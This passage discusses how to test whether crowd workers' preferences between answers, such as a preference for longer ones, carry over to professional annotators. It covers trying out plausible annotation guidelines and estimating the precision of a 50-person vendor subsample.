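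Giving Prolific workers the vendor's guidelines probably deserves priority, since the earlier evidence shows that instructions can change judgments and the guidelines add little beyond reading time. Most guidelines are confidential, but some researchers have described theirs. NVIDIA, for example, instructed annotators to focus on substance over style. A researcher who doesn't know the real guidelines can test several plausible versions. If Prolific workers prefer the longer answer under every version, including one with an instruction to avoid unnecessary length, the finding is much more likely to apply to professionals. If the preference disappears under a mild instruction to favor concise answers, the researcher can't say much about professional annotators without knowing their guidelines.

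Of these remedies, only a small vendor subsample provides evidence about professional annotators themselves. Suppose 50 of them each judge 20 of the same pairs as 222 Prolific workers. With the same correlation of 0.1, the researcher could estimate the difference between the groups to within about six percentage points. That would be enough to detect a 12-point gap, but not to distinguish a five-point gap from none. The subsample would be most useful when the Prolific result is strong. If 75% of Prolific workers preferred one kind of answer, 50 vendor annotators could show whether most professionals in that workforce probably did too.
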